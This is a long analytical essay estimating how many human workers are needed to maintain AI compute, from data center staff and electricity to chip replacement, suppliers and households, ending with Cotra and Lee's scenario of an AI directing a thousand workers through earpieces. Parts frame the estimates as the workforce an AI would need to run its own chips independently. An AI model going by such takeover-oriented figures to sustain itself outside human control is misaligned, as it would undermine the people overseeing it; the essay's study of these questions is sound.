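The estimates range from thousands to millions of people, depending on the size of the compute base and on whether the aim is to keep existing chips running or also to replace them. A few thousand people can keep a 1 GW campus running, and a few thousand more can keep it supplied with new hardware. For the world's 2025 stock, tens of thousands can keep the chips running, but keeping the number of chips constant takes well over 100,000. At 370 GW, the operating workforce is around half a million and the replacement workforce is in the millions. Cotra's guess of tens of millions is at least a hundred times the central total for 30 GW, but the guess may include the supporting workforce, which the table leaves out.

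### Which number matters most

Changing one input at a time, with the others at their central values, shows where better data would help.

| Input | Range tried | Total for 30 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Data center staff | 0.15 to 1.5 per MW | 176,000 to 216,000 |
| Electricity workers | 0.65 to 4.2 per MW | 176,000 to 282,000 |
| Lifetime of chips and servers | 10 years to 3 years | 134,000 to 256,000 |
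| Labor per server rack | 1 to 4 person-years | 150,000 to 258,000 |

Hardware lifetime and rack labor matter about equally, and their effects compound. If each rack takes four person-years and lasts only three years, the total rises to 375,000, because the extra labor recurs more often. Replacement therefore affects the total most, but it has the weakest evidence because the labor per rack is an assumption. Published hours per rack from a server manufacturer would improve this estimate more than further data center job announcements would.

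Electricity has the largest effect on the total for the operating workforce alone, and can move it from 45,000 to as low as 34,500 or as high as 141,000. Grid labor has the widest range of any row, from 600 people for dedicated lines to 39,000 for a share of the whole grid.

The coefficients are unlikely to all be at the low end or all at the high end of their ranges. If the errors in data center staff, electricity and replacement are independent, they partly cancel. Taking the square root of the sum of their squares narrows the range from 96,000–501,000 to about 115,000–400,000. The narrower range is probably too narrow, because some errors would affect several rows together. For example, countries that employ more people per power plant may also employ more people per factory.

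The size of the stock is uncertain too. If sites draw only twice as much power as their chips, a rougher ratio that Epoch AI also gives, the stock is 24 GW and the central total is 149,000. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had bought the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, but that only 12 to 16 million were in operation, depending on how long installation takes. Chips that aren't installed yet don't need power, so the operating workforce at that date may have been only 27,000 to 36,000.

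Worldwide AI computing capacity is certainly larger now. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the capacity added each quarter is doubling every nine months. At 60 GW, the rough figure for the end of 2026, the central estimate is 90,000 operating workers and 282,000 replacement workers.

### When minimum scale stops mattering

The minimum crew no longer raises the estimate of data center staff above about 60 MW. A power plant crew covering two round-the-clock posts matches the plant's central staffing coefficient at about 42 MW. A site of about 100 MW is therefore large enough that neither minimum raises its total, if it buys its fuel and hardware from industries with other customers.

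Without those customers, the thresholds are much higher. A gas supply that needs 200 people to keep its pipeline open would reach the central fuel coefficient at 270 MW. The guess for the chip industry was a minimum of 50,000 people, which equals its share of 1.1 workers per megawatt at about 45 GW. The other workers in the count come to 5.1 per megawatt, so the chip industry's minimum is more than half of the total for any compute base below about 10 GW.

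| Size | Total if others also buy chips | Total if AI is the only customer for chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 94 | about 50,000 |
| 1 GW | 6,200 | about 55,000 |
| 30 GW | 186,000 | about 203,000 |
| 370 GW | 2.3 million | 2.3 million |

On these numbers, the world's stock of AI compute passed the 45 GW threshold during 2026. At the end of 2025 it was too small to keep a minimal chip industry fully occupied with replacements, but at around 60 GW it is large enough. The threshold depends on the estimate that a minimal chip industry needs 50,000 people. If it needs 200,000 once specialist suppliers are included, the threshold rises to about 180 GW. A stockpile of chips would remove the need for this minimum workforce until the chips ran out.

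### How likely is 370 GW?

The 370 GW forecast comes from Europe 2031, which adapts an earlier forecast by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. That group expected 435 GW by 2030. Europe 2031 assumes that a shortage of the most advanced lithography machines will slow annual growth from 2.2 times now to 1.25 times by 2031.

As a check, it estimates that there will be around 700 of these machines by 2031, and that they could in theory make chips for 780 to 870 GW between 2026 and 2031. If half of that capacity went to AI, it would cover 390 to 430 GW, which is more than the roughly 343 GW of new chips the forecast requires. This shows only that the number of machines doesn't rule out the forecast, since memory and packaging could run short first.

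Other forecasts are lower. Bain's *Technology Report* puts the world's computing needs at up to 200 GW by 2030, which implies 1.2 million workers at the central coefficients. Ostrovsky thinks American AI data centers could reach 100 GW by the end of the decade if the trend continues. According to Epoch AI, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States, so 100 GW there suggests about 140 GW and 860,000 workers worldwide.

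Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, reports an IEA forecast of much slower growth. Doubling the 30 GW would give only 60 GW and 372,000 workers. Chip sales suggest the stock has already reached that size. Part of the disagreement may be over what to measure, because installed capacity can grow faster than the electricity sites use. But the forecasts differ by a factor of six, which is more than the gap between the low and high coefficients.

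### What the totals leave out

The table's largest omission at present is growth, because it covers a constant stock and the stock doubled in 2025. Adding a megawatt takes about 45 person-years of work, including 12.5 for a gas plant. At that rate, the 15 GW shipped in 2025 took 675,000 people, or about 490,000 if existing power plants could supply it all. Either figure is several times the 141,000 people needed to maintain a constant 30 GW.

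In 2031, growing by a quarter to reach 373 GW would mean adding 75 GW in a year. That would take 3.4 million people, on top of the 2.3 million who maintain the stock. If growth then stopped, most of those 3.4 million could leave and all the chips would keep running.

The totals also leave out chip designers, AI researchers and most head-office staff at the companies involved. They don't cover replacing transmission lines, drilling rigs or mining equipment, or repairing the network cables between sites. They also exclude the supporting workforce, which could easily be larger than everything in the table. The totals are best read as estimates of how many people work directly on AI's equipment and energy, and they could be too high or too low by a factor of about two or three.

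### What each size could run

A headcount is more informative if we also know how much work the chips can do. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* tries to measure this by comparing the text that OpenAI's models process with the amount of thinking a person does in a day, both in tokens (words or pieces of words).

The estimate of OpenAI's daily token output starts with the company's hardware in autumn 2025, which was equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s. About 44% of it ran models for users, and the rest was for training and experiments. Epoch AI assumes the chips achieve 5% to 30% of their rated speed, which gives about 10²⁵ calculations a day. GPT-5 needs perhaps 100 to 600 billion calculations per token, so OpenAI could produce 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. A separate calculation from ChatGPT's 4 billion daily messages gives about 20 trillion. Epoch AI combines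 the two methods to estimate 19 trillion.

The harder step is deciding how many tokens equal a day of human work. People think at around 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in eight hours. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by that figure gives 80 million digital workers, but this assumes that a token from GPT-5 is worth as much as a token of human thought. Epoch AI's second approach uses software tasks from METR. GPT-5 uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. Multiplying by eight for a full working day gives an estimate of 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combines the two approaches to get a median of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

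These workers are equivalent to people only on tasks that the models can already perform, and even that may be an overstatement. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that its staff tried six models, including the strongest public ones, on real tasks in November 2026, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees.

OpenAI's fleet grew quickly in autumn 2025, so the earlier figure of 7 million digital workers has to be scaled up before it is divided by year-end power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts the year-end fleet at 1.74 million H100 equivalents and 1.9 GW, most likely of IT power. Scaling the 7 million in proportion to the fleet gives 11 million digital workers, and multiplying the power by 1.3 for cooling and losses gives about 2.5 GW at the site. Each gigawatt of facility power therefore runs about 700,000 H100 equivalents, which support 4.4 million digital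 workers.

| Size | Digital workers at OpenAI's 2025 ratio | Human workers | Humans per 1,000 digital workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 44,000 | 94 | 2.1 |
| 1 GW | 4.4 million | 6,200 | 1.4 |
| 30 GW | 132 million | 186,000 | 1.4 |
| 370 GW | 1.6 billion | 2.3 million | 1.4 |

Ostrovsky says that training a recent frontier model takes around 10²⁶ calculations. Even the smallest of these compute bases, a 10 MW cluster, could do that in about nine months at 30% of its rated speed. A 1 GW site would have about as much computing capacity as xAI's whole fleet did at the end of 2025.

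### Human workers per AI worker

At the central values, one human supports about 700 digital workers, or about 2,900 counting only the operating workforce. The ratio would more than double if OpenAI used its whole fleet to run models instead of keeping over half for training and experiments.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the estimated number of digital workers. One human supports 40 of them at the low end of Epoch AI's interval and 30,000 at the high end. Epoch AI also mentions an older method, which divides the available computing by an estimate of how much computing the human brain does. That method gives only about 100,000 digital workers for the autumn fleet, or ten per human at the central staffing figures.

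If a small cluster had to support its own chip industry, its 44,000 digital workers would need about 50,000 humans, more than one each. A single ratio of humans to AIs is therefore hard to trust unless it is given with the size of the compute stock and who else is buying chips.

Newer estimates give ratios of a similar order of magnitude. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, start from the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which limits how many AI chips the industry can make. They project how many chips could use the memory shipped from 2025 through 2027, then multiply by the number of AI agents each chip can run at once. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the result as 33 to 171 million simultaneous agents using frontier models. Because these agents run day and night, they could work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees.

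Li and Bye count chips rather than gigawatts. If the stock of chips reaches 60 GW at the end of 2026 and doubles again in 2027, the chips shipped over the three years will draw about 105 GW and need 650,000 human workers. One human would then support roughly 200 to 1,100 AI workers. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper and more efficient model, the same hardware could do as many hours of work as 8 billion employees, or about 12,000 per human. These figures assume that all the chips run agents and none train new models.

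01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) gives a much lower count of 6.8 million AI workers worldwide in early 2026. One of its three methods estimates how many digital employees AI services' annual revenue of roughly $90 billion could pay for. For a 30 GW compute base, the paper's total means one human for every 37 AI workers. But revenue limits how much AI work people buy today, and that limit would not apply to an AI running its own chips.

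All these ratios change quickly as hardware and software improve. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew much faster than raw computing capacity, which grew 2.6×. Power grew only about 1.9×, so each megawatt could run about 2.5 times as many agents as a year earlier. If the agents do the same work, the ratio falls from 1.4 humans per 1,000 AI workers to about 0.6 in a year. A company that switches to larger models or lets its models reason for longer loses some of this gain.

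The number of workers per megawatt hardly changes. The main exception is server assembly, which depends on the number of racks. If the next generation of racks drew twice the power and took no more labor to build, servers would need 1.2 workers per megawatt instead of 2.4, and the central total would fall from 6.2 per megawatt to 5.0.

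## Suppliers, households and a check from spending

The direct total for 30 GW, 186,000 workers, includes the technicians who replace dead power supplies and the line crews, but not the workers who make their tools, truck tires and diesel. Each of these items takes very little labor per megawatt, but there are thousands of them, and every supplier has suppliers of its own. There are too many to list one by one, so economists trace them through payments between industries.

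### Tracing the suppliers' suppliers

The method is called input-output analysis, and the economist Wassily Leontief won a Nobel Prize for developing it. It starts from a table of how much each industry buys from every other industry. Dividing each purchase by the buyer's total output shows, for example, how many cents' worth of steel go into a dollar's worth of trucks. The total labor behind a purchase is then

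$$L = l\,(I-A)^{-1}f$$

*L* is the total number of workers. *f* is final demand, or what end users buy, such as a data center's electricity for a year. *l* lists the workers each industry employs per dollar of output. *A* is the table of purchases between industries. Its entry in row *i* and column *j* is the amount of industry *i*'s product that goes into a dollar of industry *j*'s. *I* is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ converts final demand into each industry's total output, including what the industries make for each other.

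An invented economy with two industries is small enough to solve by hand. Each dollar of electricity takes 50 cents of fuel, and each dollar of fuel takes 40 cents of electricity to run pumps and compressors. The electricity industry employs two workers per million dollars of output and the fuel industry employs four. A data center buys $100 million of electricity. If *E* and *F* are the total output of electricity and fuel in millions of dollars, then

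$$E = 100 + 0.4F, \qquad F = 0.5E$$

Substituting the second equation into the first gives *E* = 100 + 0.2*E*, so *E* is 125 and *F* is 62.5. The electricity industry needs 250 workers and the fuel industry needs another 250, for a total of 500. Counting only the workers who generate the data center's own $100 million of electricity would give 200. The matrix gives the same answer:

$$(I-A)^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1 & -0.4\\ -0.5 & 1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1.25 & 0.5\\ 0.625 & 1.25\end{pmatrix}$$

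Its first column shows that each dollar of electricity for the data center takes $1.25 of electricity and 62.5 cents of fuel in total.

We can also follow the chain step by step. The data center's electricity takes 200 workers, and the fuel for it takes another 200. The electricity used to produce that fuel takes 40, and the fuel for that electricity takes 40 more. These four steps account for 480 of the 500 workers, and the remaining steps add fewer and fewer.

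The method assumes that half the output always takes half the workers, so it doesn't account for minimum scale. It also leaves out machines and buildings, because the standard tables treat them as final purchases rather than as inputs. The calculation includes the tires and diesel for the line crew's truck, for example, but not the truck itself unless someone adds it separately.

### Published multipliers

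Economists usually summarize the result as an employment multiplier, the number of jobs in the whole economy for each job in the industry. The additional jobs are either indirect, which come from what the industry buys from suppliers, or induced, which come from what workers buy with their wages, such as groceries and haircuts. Many headline figures combine the two.

The Semiconductor Industry Association and Oxford Economics estimated in *Chipping In* (2021) that each American chip worker supports 5.7 other jobs. The association represents the chip companies, which were then asking Congress for factory subsidies. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with some union funding, put the number for utilities at about 9.6 in *Updated employment multipliers for the U.S. economy* (2019). Both figures include jobs from workers' spending. The number for utilities is high because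 they employ few people themselves and buy a lot of fuel and equipment.

There are several competing estimates for data centers. JLARC commissioned one from the Weldon Cooper Center, which used IMPLAN, commercial software that divides the economy into 546 industries. IMPLAN's standard figures put data centers' electricity spending at under 1% of their output, while the companies themselves put it at about 40% of operating costs. The center's correction lowered the operating multiplier by about 20%, presumably because a dollar of electricity supports relatively few jobs.

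The corrected model gives 4,373 direct operating jobs, 6,615 supplier jobs and 3,830 jobs from workers' spending, or 1.5 supplier jobs and 0.9 induced jobs for each direct one. But the model counts contractors who work full-time at a data center as suppliers, and there are about as many of them as there are direct employees. If we count them as data center staff instead, there are about 8,700 people on site and 2,200 supplier jobs elsewhere in Virginia, or 0.26 for each person on site. This reclassification alone cuts the supplier ratio by a factor of six.

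Mangum Economics, whose consultants have data center clients, estimates the jobs that Virginia's data centers support every two years for a regional technology association. Its 2024 study counted 12,140 operating jobs and 3.5 additional jobs for each operating job, according to *Virginia Data Centers Supported 78,140 Jobs and $31.4 Billion in Economic Output*. NVTC (2026), the association's announcement of the latest study, gives the number of additional jobs per operating job only as "more than two". The latest study's sponsors include Dominion Energy, which sells electricity to data centers, the data center company CloudHQ, and the economic development agencies of three counties.

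PwC's *Economic Contributions of Data Centers in the United States, 2023-2024* starts with 49,000 direct jobs in Virginia, four times Mangum's number for the year before. For each direct job, it adds 1.6 jobs from operations, or 2.5 when capital spending is included. Another 31,540 Virginians have jobs that depend on data centers in other states, which brings the total to 201,100. *Beyond Data Centers* reports that PwC found 6.5 additional jobs per direct job nationwide between 2017 and 2023. A national study can include a supplier in Ohio that a Virginia study leaves out, which explains some of the difference. An industry group paid for PwC's earlier national count.

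Multiplying the 186,000 by any of these figures would count suppliers twice, because most of those workers, including the gas crews and server assemblers, already supply data centers. The direct total has about 12 workers for every one on a data center's staff, which is more than the multiplier in any of the data center studies. It's higher because it includes workers in the hardware supply chain worldwide, while a state study counts only workers in that state.

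### Where Virginia's 74,000 jobs come from

JLARC's headline figure is that data centers provide 74,000 jobs in Virginia, of which only about 15,000 come from operations. The other 59,000 come from construction: 35,110 direct jobs, 9,945 at suppliers and 13,992 from workers' spending. The industry's workforce is therefore 4,400, 8,700, 15,000 or 74,000, depending on which jobs we count.

Most of the construction jobs exist because the industry is growing. Virginia built over a quarter of its data center floor space in 2022 and 2023, or roughly 8 million square feet a year. Replacing its 63 million square feet over 25 years would take 2.5 million square feet a year. At that rate, the 59,000 construction jobs would fall to about 19,000, and the total would be around 34,000.

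The 74,000 figure also omits much of the work behind Virginia's data centers, because it is done in places like Taiwan. Equipment makes up 68% of data centers' capital spending, but the modelers assumed that only a quarter of equipment spending stayed in the state, since Virginia has no major server manufacturers.

### Feeding and housing the workers

Workers also need food, homes and medical care, and most of them have families. UN News (2026) reports a world unemployment rate of 4.9%, or 186 million people, which implies that 3.6 billion people have jobs. The world population is about 8.3 billion, so there are 2.3 people for every worker, including the worker.

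The people who support these households need support themselves, so the calculation loops back on itself, just as fuel and electricity did. Suppose *W* people work on AI equipment and its supplies, each worker corresponds to *d* residents, and each resident takes the work of *h* support workers. If *N* is the total number of workers, there are *dN* residents and *hdN* support workers. Then *N* = *W* + *hdN*, or

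$$N = \frac{W}{1-dh}$$

The table gives a value of *h* for a plain but healthy life. The farming figure is close to the current American ratio, and the rest are assumptions.

| Support | Workers per 1,000 residents | How soon the workforce would suffer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Growing food | 7 | Within a year or so, as stocks ran out |
| Processing and delivering food | 8 | Days to weeks |
| Water, waste and housing repair | 10 | Days for water, years for roofs |
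| Health care | 15 | Days for injuries, years for much else |
| Clothes and household goods | 5 | Years |
| Schools and training | 15 | One or two decades |
| Total | 60 | |

Support workers need suppliers too, such as the people who make tractors and fertilizer for farmers and drugs for hospitals. If we allow one supplier for every support worker, the total rises to 120 per 1,000 residents. With *d* at 2.3, *N* is then 1.38 times *W*. The 186,000 direct workers would need another 71,000 people to support them, and the whole community would have about 590,000 residents.

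This is far from how people live now. American health care employs around 50 people per 1,000 residents, over three times the number in the table, and the table leaves out restaurants, banks, sports and television. About three-quarters of the world's output goes to household consumption and public services. If three-quarters of workers produce those goods and services, only one in four is free for anything else, and *N* is four times *W*. The same 186,000 workers would then belong to a workforce of 744,000 and a population of 1.7 million. Even these totals may be too low, because farms and hospitals also have to replace their own equipment.

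A community of working adults with no children, retirees or schools could last for decades. It would have a *d* of 1 and need 90 support workers per 1,000 residents. It would need only 204,000 workers in total, and they would be the entire population. But they would grow old with nobody to replace them, so a workforce that has to last for several generations needs children, teachers and people to look after both.

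Moving from the childless community to present living standards multiplies the population by eight without adding anyone who works on a chip, a power plant or a server. JLARC's model has about 0.35 induced jobs for each direct or supplier job in operations, close to the 0.38 support workers in the table. The match is mostly coincidence, because JLARC's figure includes jobs in Virginia restaurants but not jobs growing food in California.

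### The smallest industrial population

The estimates so far are for support workers who can buy tractors and drugs from a larger economy. It would be much harder for the community to make everything itself. Estimates of how many people that would take come mostly from discussions of space settlement and range from 110 to a billion.

Jean-Marc Salotti's *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet* (2020) compares the working hours needed to survive on Mars with the hours settlers have available. Larger groups do better because one person can make glass or maintain the air supply for everybody, and Salotti finds that 110 people are enough. But this estimate only covers survival using equipment the settlers brought and simple local production, not the work of making advanced chips.

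Elon Musk, in *Making Humans a Multi-Planetary Species* (2017), put the threshold for a self-sustaining city on Mars at a million people. The novelist Charles Stross, in *Insufficient data* (2010), suggested that maintaining our current level of technology takes 100 million to a billion people. He reasoned that modern technology depends on a huge number of specialists and the people who teach and support them. Neither figure comes from a detailed count.

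The answer probably depends mainly on the number of specialties. Suppose a society needs 20,000 skills and 20 people with each skill, so that some can retire while others train. That takes 400,000 workers, or 920,000 residents at the world's ratio of residents to workers. With ten times as many skills, the society needs 9.2 million residents. Stross's lower figure would require more than two million skills at 20 people each. That seems like too many, although some skills need many more than 20 people, such as nursing, where a single hospital needs more than 20.

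A figure in the low millions therefore seems possible for a society that makes its own chips, but it could be too high or too low by a factor of ten or more. It would apply only if no outside economy and no stockpiles remained, so it is not an estimate of the workforce that AI uses today.

### Dividing the money by output per worker

Spending provides a top-down check on the count. The price of a server pays for wages and profits at the company that sold it, its suppliers, their suppliers, and so on back to the mine. Dividing total spending by average output per worker therefore gives a rough count of everyone in the supply chain, but not the people who feed and house them.

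Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, totals the 2026 capital spending plans of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX at up to $828 billion. Some of that is not for AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses and SpaceX builds rockets. The total also omits other companies that buy AI hardware, so the two errors partly cancel. Gartner's broader forecast, reported by Tarre (2026) in *Gartner sees AI spending hit USD $2.59 trillion in 2026*, puts AI infrastructure spending at $1.43 trillion. But that figure includes both AI servers and the rental of computing on such servers (Gartner, 2026), so it probably counts some hardware twice.

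The International Monetary Fund projects world output of $123.6 trillion in 2026, according to Voronoi's *The World’s 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026*. That is about $34,000 for each of 3.6 billion workers. For a rich economy, JLARC's model of Virginia gives $9.1 billion of output for 74,000 jobs, or $123,000 each. The $828 billion therefore corresponds to 24 million workers at the world average or 6.7 million at the Virginia rate. The first figure is within Cotra's guess of tens of millions, but it contains two large errors.

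Chip companies are making extraordinary profits, and that money doesn't pay for labor. Newton's *Follow the Money* (2026) lists operating margins of 60% at Nvidia, 54% at TSMC, and 53% and 66% at the memory makers SK Hynix and Micron. We shouldn't subtract all of this profit, because average output per worker already includes ordinary profits, rent and wear on equipment. Labor received only 52.4% of the world's income in 2024, according to the International Labour Organization's *WESO Update May 2025* (2025). We need the price the same hardware would have if the chip companies earned ordinary margins.

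Suppose $70 of every $100 spent on servers goes to a chip designer with Nvidia's margin, which pays $18 of it to chip factories and memory makers with margins of 54%. If all of these companies had margins of 10% instead, the factories and memory makers would charge about $9. The designer's costs would fall from $28 to $19, and it would charge $21 instead of $70, so the $100 of servers would cost about $51. The split is an assumption, and it overstates Nvidia's share for buyers like Google that design many of their own chips.

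This correction applies only to the servers. Alphabet said that servers and networking took about 65% of its infrastructure spending in the third quarter and data centers the other 35% (quoted in Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). If the same split holds for all five companies, the $828 billion buys what $566 billion would buy at ordinary margins.

The other source of error is that most of this spending is for growth. At 6,000 racks per gigawatt and $3.9 million per rack, the hardware for a gigawatt costs $23 billion. Alphabet's split implies about $13 billion more for the buildings and their equipment, bringing the total to $36 billion. At that price, $828 billion pays for 23 GW, which is plausible for five companies in a year when the world's stock is growing by around 30 GW.

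Maintaining a constant 30 GW costs much less. Each year, replacing a fifth of the hardware (6 GW) costs $140 billion, and replacing a twenty-fifth of the buildings (1.2 GW) costs $15 billion. The total of $155 billion is 19% of what the five companies are spending, and at ordinary margins it would be $87 billion.

Capital spending excludes running costs, so these must be added. Thirty gigawatts running all year uses 263 terawatt-hours, which costs $21 billion at an assumed $80 per megawatt-hour. If electricity is 40% of operating costs, as JLARC was told, total operating costs are about $53 billion a year.

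| What the money pays for | Spending | Workers at $123,000 each | Workers at $34,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2026 capital spending by the five companies | $828 billion | 6.7 million | 24 million |
| The same, with chip companies at ordinary margins | $566 billion | 4.6 million | 17 million |
| Replacement for 30 GW, at ordinary margins | $87 billion | 700,000 | 2.5 million |
| Replacement and operation for 30 GW | $140 billion | 1.1 million | 4.1 million |

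The two corrections matter far more than any of the staffing coefficients. Together they reduce the first row by almost 90%, before operating costs add some of that back.

### How the three answers compare

The last row includes all the suppliers, so it should be higher than the direct total of 186,000. It is six times as high at the Virginia rate and 22 times as high at the world average. The Virginia rate is probably closer to the truth, because much of the work takes place in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, and chip factories have unusually high output per person. TSMC's expected revenue for 2025 is $1.3 million per employee. But the chain also includes people such as copper miners in poor countries, who may each produce less than $34,000 a year.

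Virginia's $123,000 may be too low. American output of $31.8 trillion, divided among roughly 163 million workers, is $195,000 per worker, and using that rate reduces the 1.1 million to about 720,000. That figure still includes chip designers, whom the direct total excludes. Subtracting the designer's own costs and margin lowers it to about 640,000.

A reasonable range for 30 GW is 600,000 to 1.1 million workers including suppliers, or two to five additional workers for each one in the direct total. Some of these additional workers are in sales, accounting and other jobs that a buyer pays for but that aren't needed to run the machines, so the range is a better estimate of employment at today's companies than of the minimum workforce physically required. Some may also belong in the direct total, if server assembly takes much more labor than that total assumes.

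Adding households raises the range to 0.8 to 1.5 million workers at the plain standard, or 2.4 to 4.4 million at present living standards. In the second case, the workers and their dependents make up a population of 5.5 to 10 million.

Some calculations still give tens of millions of workers. One divides all of this year's spending by world-average output per worker, which counts Nvidia's profits and the construction boom as upkeep. Another takes the 60 GW that probably exists now, uses the same world average, and assumes everyone has present living standards, which gives about 33 million. Cotra's guess is therefore plausible if it means everyone whose work indirectly supports AI at today's productivity and standard of living, but it is much too high for the number of people needed to keep the machines running.

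## How far automation and reduced service could cut the number

The low estimate for 30 GW, 96,000 people, still assumes that companies maintain and guard their equipment much as they do now. An operator that accepts slower repairs or postpones maintenance can manage with fewer people, at least for a while. Several operators were forced to try this during the COVID-19 pandemic and labor disputes. Robots might cut the number further.

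### Crews who lived at work

In March 2020, 37 employees of NYISO, which runs New York State's power grid, moved into trailers at its two control centers to avoid infection and stayed for eight weeks. According to NYISO's *Keeping the Lights on in Unprecedented Times* (2026), 31 were grid operators, and the rest were managers, facilities staff and caterers. Daily Energy Insider's *In isolation, NYISO volunteers work to keep power running* reports that seven operators were on duty at any time, in 12-hour shifts. Staffing seven posts around the clock takes 1,176 hours a week, so the 31 operators averaged 38 hours each. That is 4.4 operators per post, close to the usual five even though nobody went on holiday.

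Thirty-seven people is very few for a grid with a peak load of about 15,000 MW, but they ran only the control rooms, while other crews ran the power plants and lines. Other operators took similar steps. The grid operator PJM isolated its control-room staff for 21 days, according to S&P Global (2020), and the New York Power Authority isolated 82 plant and transmission operators, according to Relay (2020).

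Power plants had to decide about mechanics and electricians as well as operators, and EPRI, the power industry's research institute, described their choices in September 2020. Plants that isolated their staff typically housed two shifts in hotels or camping trailers for 14 days, while two more shifts waited at home to replace them. One utility also kept a fifth team for emergencies. Two people on 12-hour shifts can cover a post around the clock for two weeks if each works 84 hours a week. Four people taking turns average 42 hours a week, which they could keep up for much longer.

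Some plants kept full maintenance crews, some kept skeleton crews that did only the work that safety or regulations required, and others had no maintenance staff at all. Plants that had planned to shut down for overhauls in the spring postponed them until the fall or did only the most urgent parts. A turbine overhaul can usually be delayed six months but not indefinitely, so the plants still needed the missing mechanics later.

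### Plants run by managers

Con Edison, New York City's utility, locked out its union workers on July 1, 2012. One of its senior vice presidents told state legislators that about 1,000 supervisors, 1,500 support staff and nearly 700 contractors were doing the field work, on 12-hour days, six or seven days a week (Bussanich, 2012, *Con Edison Says Operations Are Running Safely*). The executive also said that the supervisors had risen through the ranks, that the company offered three-day refresher courses, and that meter reading, call centers and back-office work had lower priority.

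The executive said that crews restored power in 2.5 hours on average, compared with 4.9 hours in the same part of July 2011. The union's president called the testimony false and said the replacements were only bandaging the network. Milder July weather could also explain the faster repairs.

At 72 hours a week, those 3,200 people worked as many hours as 5,760 people working 40-hour weeks. Before an earlier contract deadline, The New York Sun's *Midnight Deadline for Consolidated Edison, Union Talks* reported that the company had 5,000 managers and that union members made up close to 65% of the workforce, which implies about 9,300 union members. If that was still roughly true in 2012, Con Edison kept its system running with about 60% of the usual union hours, partly by leaving some work undone.

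The lockout lasted less than four weeks. Crews began returning as severe storms approached, according to WNYC's *Con Ed, Union Strike Deal to End Lockout* (2012), so the managers never had to handle the storms alone. A strike in 1983 lasted nine weeks. During that strike, a 20-block area of New York lost power for days after a water main broke, according to The New York Sun's *Union Says Tentative Deal Reached With Con Ed*.

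A longer lockout at the gas utility National Grid went worse. Managers and contractors ran part of the Massachusetts gas network from June 2018 until an agreement in January 2019. All were certified to work on gas pipes, but a union president told WBUR (2018) that few had recently worked on pipes with gas in them. CBS News' *National Grid Shuts Off Gas To Hundreds In Woburn; State Orders Moratorium* reports that in October a replacement worker let too much gas into part of the system during routine maintenance, and crews went door to door shutting off gas to about 300 customers. WBUR's *National Grid reaches tentative agreement with unions* (2019) reports that the state then stopped all pipeline work except emergency and compliance jobs.

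The most recent case is BP's refinery in Whiting, Indiana, which can process 440,000 barrels of oil a day. BP locked out about 800 workers on March 19, 2026, and brought in temporary workers (Reuters, *BP lockout at Indiana refinery stretches into second month*, 2026). Nearly 700 were still locked out eight months later (Buganski, *Locked-out BP workers could owe thousands in unemployment benefits*, 2026). ExxonMobil did the same to about 650 refinery workers in Beaumont, Texas, for ten months in 2021 and 2022 (Ramirez-Franco, *Inside the nearly 5-month labor lockout at BP's Whiting refinery*, 2026).

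Whiting is better evidence that a company can replace particular workers than that it can run a refinery with fewer people. The union members were only about a quarter of the site's workers, according to Bloomberg Law's *BP’s Whiting Refinery USW Workers Authorize Potential Strike* (2026). BP's refinery manager said in Chemical Processing's *Union Leaders Criticize BP's Lockout of Over 800 Workers at Indiana Refinery* (2026) that the replacements had already completed over 80,000 hours of training in the previous year, or about 100 hours for each job they took over. It isn't clear how much maintenance BP has postponed.

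### Data centers without staff

In 2018 Microsoft put 855 servers in a sealed container on the seabed off Scotland and ran them there for just over two years with no staff on site. Six failed, compared with eight of 135 in a similar test on land, according to TechRadar's *Goodbye Natick*. Microsoft suggested that the nitrogen inside the container corroded parts less than oxygen would, and that no staff were there to cause faults by bumping into equipment.

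Microsoft has since dropped its undersea server project, although it says the idea worked. The undersea servers failed at about 0.35% a year, and AI servers would probably fail much more often. Meta's training job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. If 14% of those interruptions required a new part, about 12% of servers would need one each year.

An owner could leave those servers broken and send in a crew twice a year. Ascierto and colleagues report that large operators already use this approach, called "fail in place". It saves little labor, though, because server repairs occupy only 41 of the 311 people at the hypothetical 1 GW campus described earlier. Cutting power and cooling engineers would save more. The campus has 20 round-the-clock engineering posts, which take 100 people, mostly so that help is close by when a pump or breaker fails. Replacing them with four roving posts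 would reduce the 100 people to 20. If cameras or robots also replaced the 50 guards inside the buildings, the staff would fall to 181, or 0.18 per megawatt. That is close to the low coefficient of 0.15, so the low totals already allow for a fairly lean data center.

In IT Brew's *Some cloud experts say lights-out data centers are a bright idea* (2025), an executive at NTT, a large data center operator, says that unstaffed data centers were once the norm and that the industry gradually moved to staffed ones. Customers who pay for constant service presumably want someone there. An AI that could tolerate a day-long outage in part of a site would have less need for on-site staff.

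### A thousand workers and the last 1%

Cotra's thousand unskilled workers, taking instructions from an AI through earpieces, would need far more than a lean data center. In the *Asterisk* conversation, Cotra and Lee agreed that an AI could probably direct such people long before robots could replace them. Lee thought this might be possible a decade or more earlier, but he disagreed with the figure of a thousand.

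He first argued that if a thousand human bodies were enough, the AI wouldn't need humans. It could use a thousand bad humanoid robots instead, repairing or replacing them as they broke down every week. Cotra replied that she was imagining millions of robots alongside the people. The people would do the leftover jobs, as in today's most automated factories, where someone still picks things up and puts them down.

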